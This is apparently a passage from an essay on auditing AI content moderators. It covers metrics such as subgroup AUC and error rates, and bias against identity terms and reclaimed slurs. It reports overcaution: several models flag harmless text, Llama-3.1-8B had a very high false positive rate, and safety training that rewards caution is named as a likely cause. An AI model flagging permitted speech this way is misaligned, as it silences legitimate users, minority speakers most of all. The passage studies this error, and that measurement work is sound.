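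Real verdicts can also have similar AUCs but very different errors. On ToxiGen, Gemma-2-9B's flags give an AUC of 0.83 and Qwen2.5-7B's give 0.80, but Gemma-2-9B flagged almost three times as many benign statements, while Qwen2.5-7B missed 14 times as many harmful ones.

The other metrics also reduce to simple combinations of rates. With *s* for the subgroup and *b* for the background,

Subgroup AUC = (TPRₛ + TNRₛ) / 2
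BNSP AUC = (TPRₛ + TNR_b) / 2
negative AEG = (FPRₛ − FPR_b) / 2
positive AEG = (TPRₛ − TPR_b) / 2

The negative AEG is now half the FPR gap. Four rates determine all five metrics, so a report on such a moderator should give those rates with their confidence intervals and leave out the AUCs. Readers can then see which error the moderator makes.

These results depend on a threshold the developer set when deciding which texts count as "safe", even if nobody outside the company knows what it is. Qwen3Guard makes part of that decision visible with a third label, "controversial", which Stranisci and colleagues counted as a flag in the rates above. An operator who sends controversial texts to a moderator instead of deleting them should calculate the rates twice, once counting these texts as flags and once not.

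### The word, the policy or general caution

Early toxicity models flagged "I am gay" because "gay" often appeared in abusive training comments. The swap tests in *Lost in Moderation* suggest that this kind of association persisted in commercial services in 2024. The imbalance in hate speech data also persisted. In HateXplain, people labelled 85% of the sentences containing neutral terms for minorities as hateful.

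With language models, the wording of the policy could also cause the error. A policy against hate speech usually lists the groups it protects, so a harmless sentence about a gay man has more words in common with the policy than one about a tall man. A developer could test this by scoring both sentences under two policies, one that lists protected groups and one that only prohibits insults and threats. If the difference in scores is smaller under the second policy, the wording contributes to the error. If it stays the same, the association between "gay" and toxicity is probably in the model. None of the audits above included this test. In Hu's study, rewording the instruction lowered Llama-3.1-8B's false positive rate on XSTest from 97% to 49%, but the study didn't repeat this check on ToxiGen.

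A model may also be too cautious about everything. Kath and colleagues summarise research in which LLaMA-2-Chat and GPT-3.5 called too many texts abusive, while models without the same safety-oriented training called too few abusive. The researchers attributed this to training that rewards caution. Such training may better explain why a model like Llama-3.1-8B flags harmless text of every kind than why a model treats "gay" and "straight" differently.

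A permissive policy doesn't always stop a model from flagging reclaimed slurs, which members of a group use for themselves in a friendly or proud way. Llama Guard 3's policy defines hate as content that demeans or dehumanises people for personal characteristics, which a friendly use of a slur within the group doesn't do. Chance and Chang tested eight language-model systems on 300 posts with slurs that members of the affected communities had labelled. Llama Guard 3 often flagged reclaimed uses, nearly always as hate, and WildGuard flagged every one. The study treated any flag as a judgment about the slur, though some of those posts may have broken a policy for another reason.

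The audit also added a statement to ShieldGemma's policy that reclaimed language is not a violation. The average probability of a violation fell by 0.13 for reclaimed uses and by 0.06 for derogatory ones. Chance and Chang call this a uniform drop that did not help the model tell the two apart, although the drop was about twice as large for reclaimed uses. Because ShieldGemma returns probabilities, comparing the AUC between derogatory and reclaimed posts before and after the change could show whether the new wording improved the ranking or only lowered the scores.
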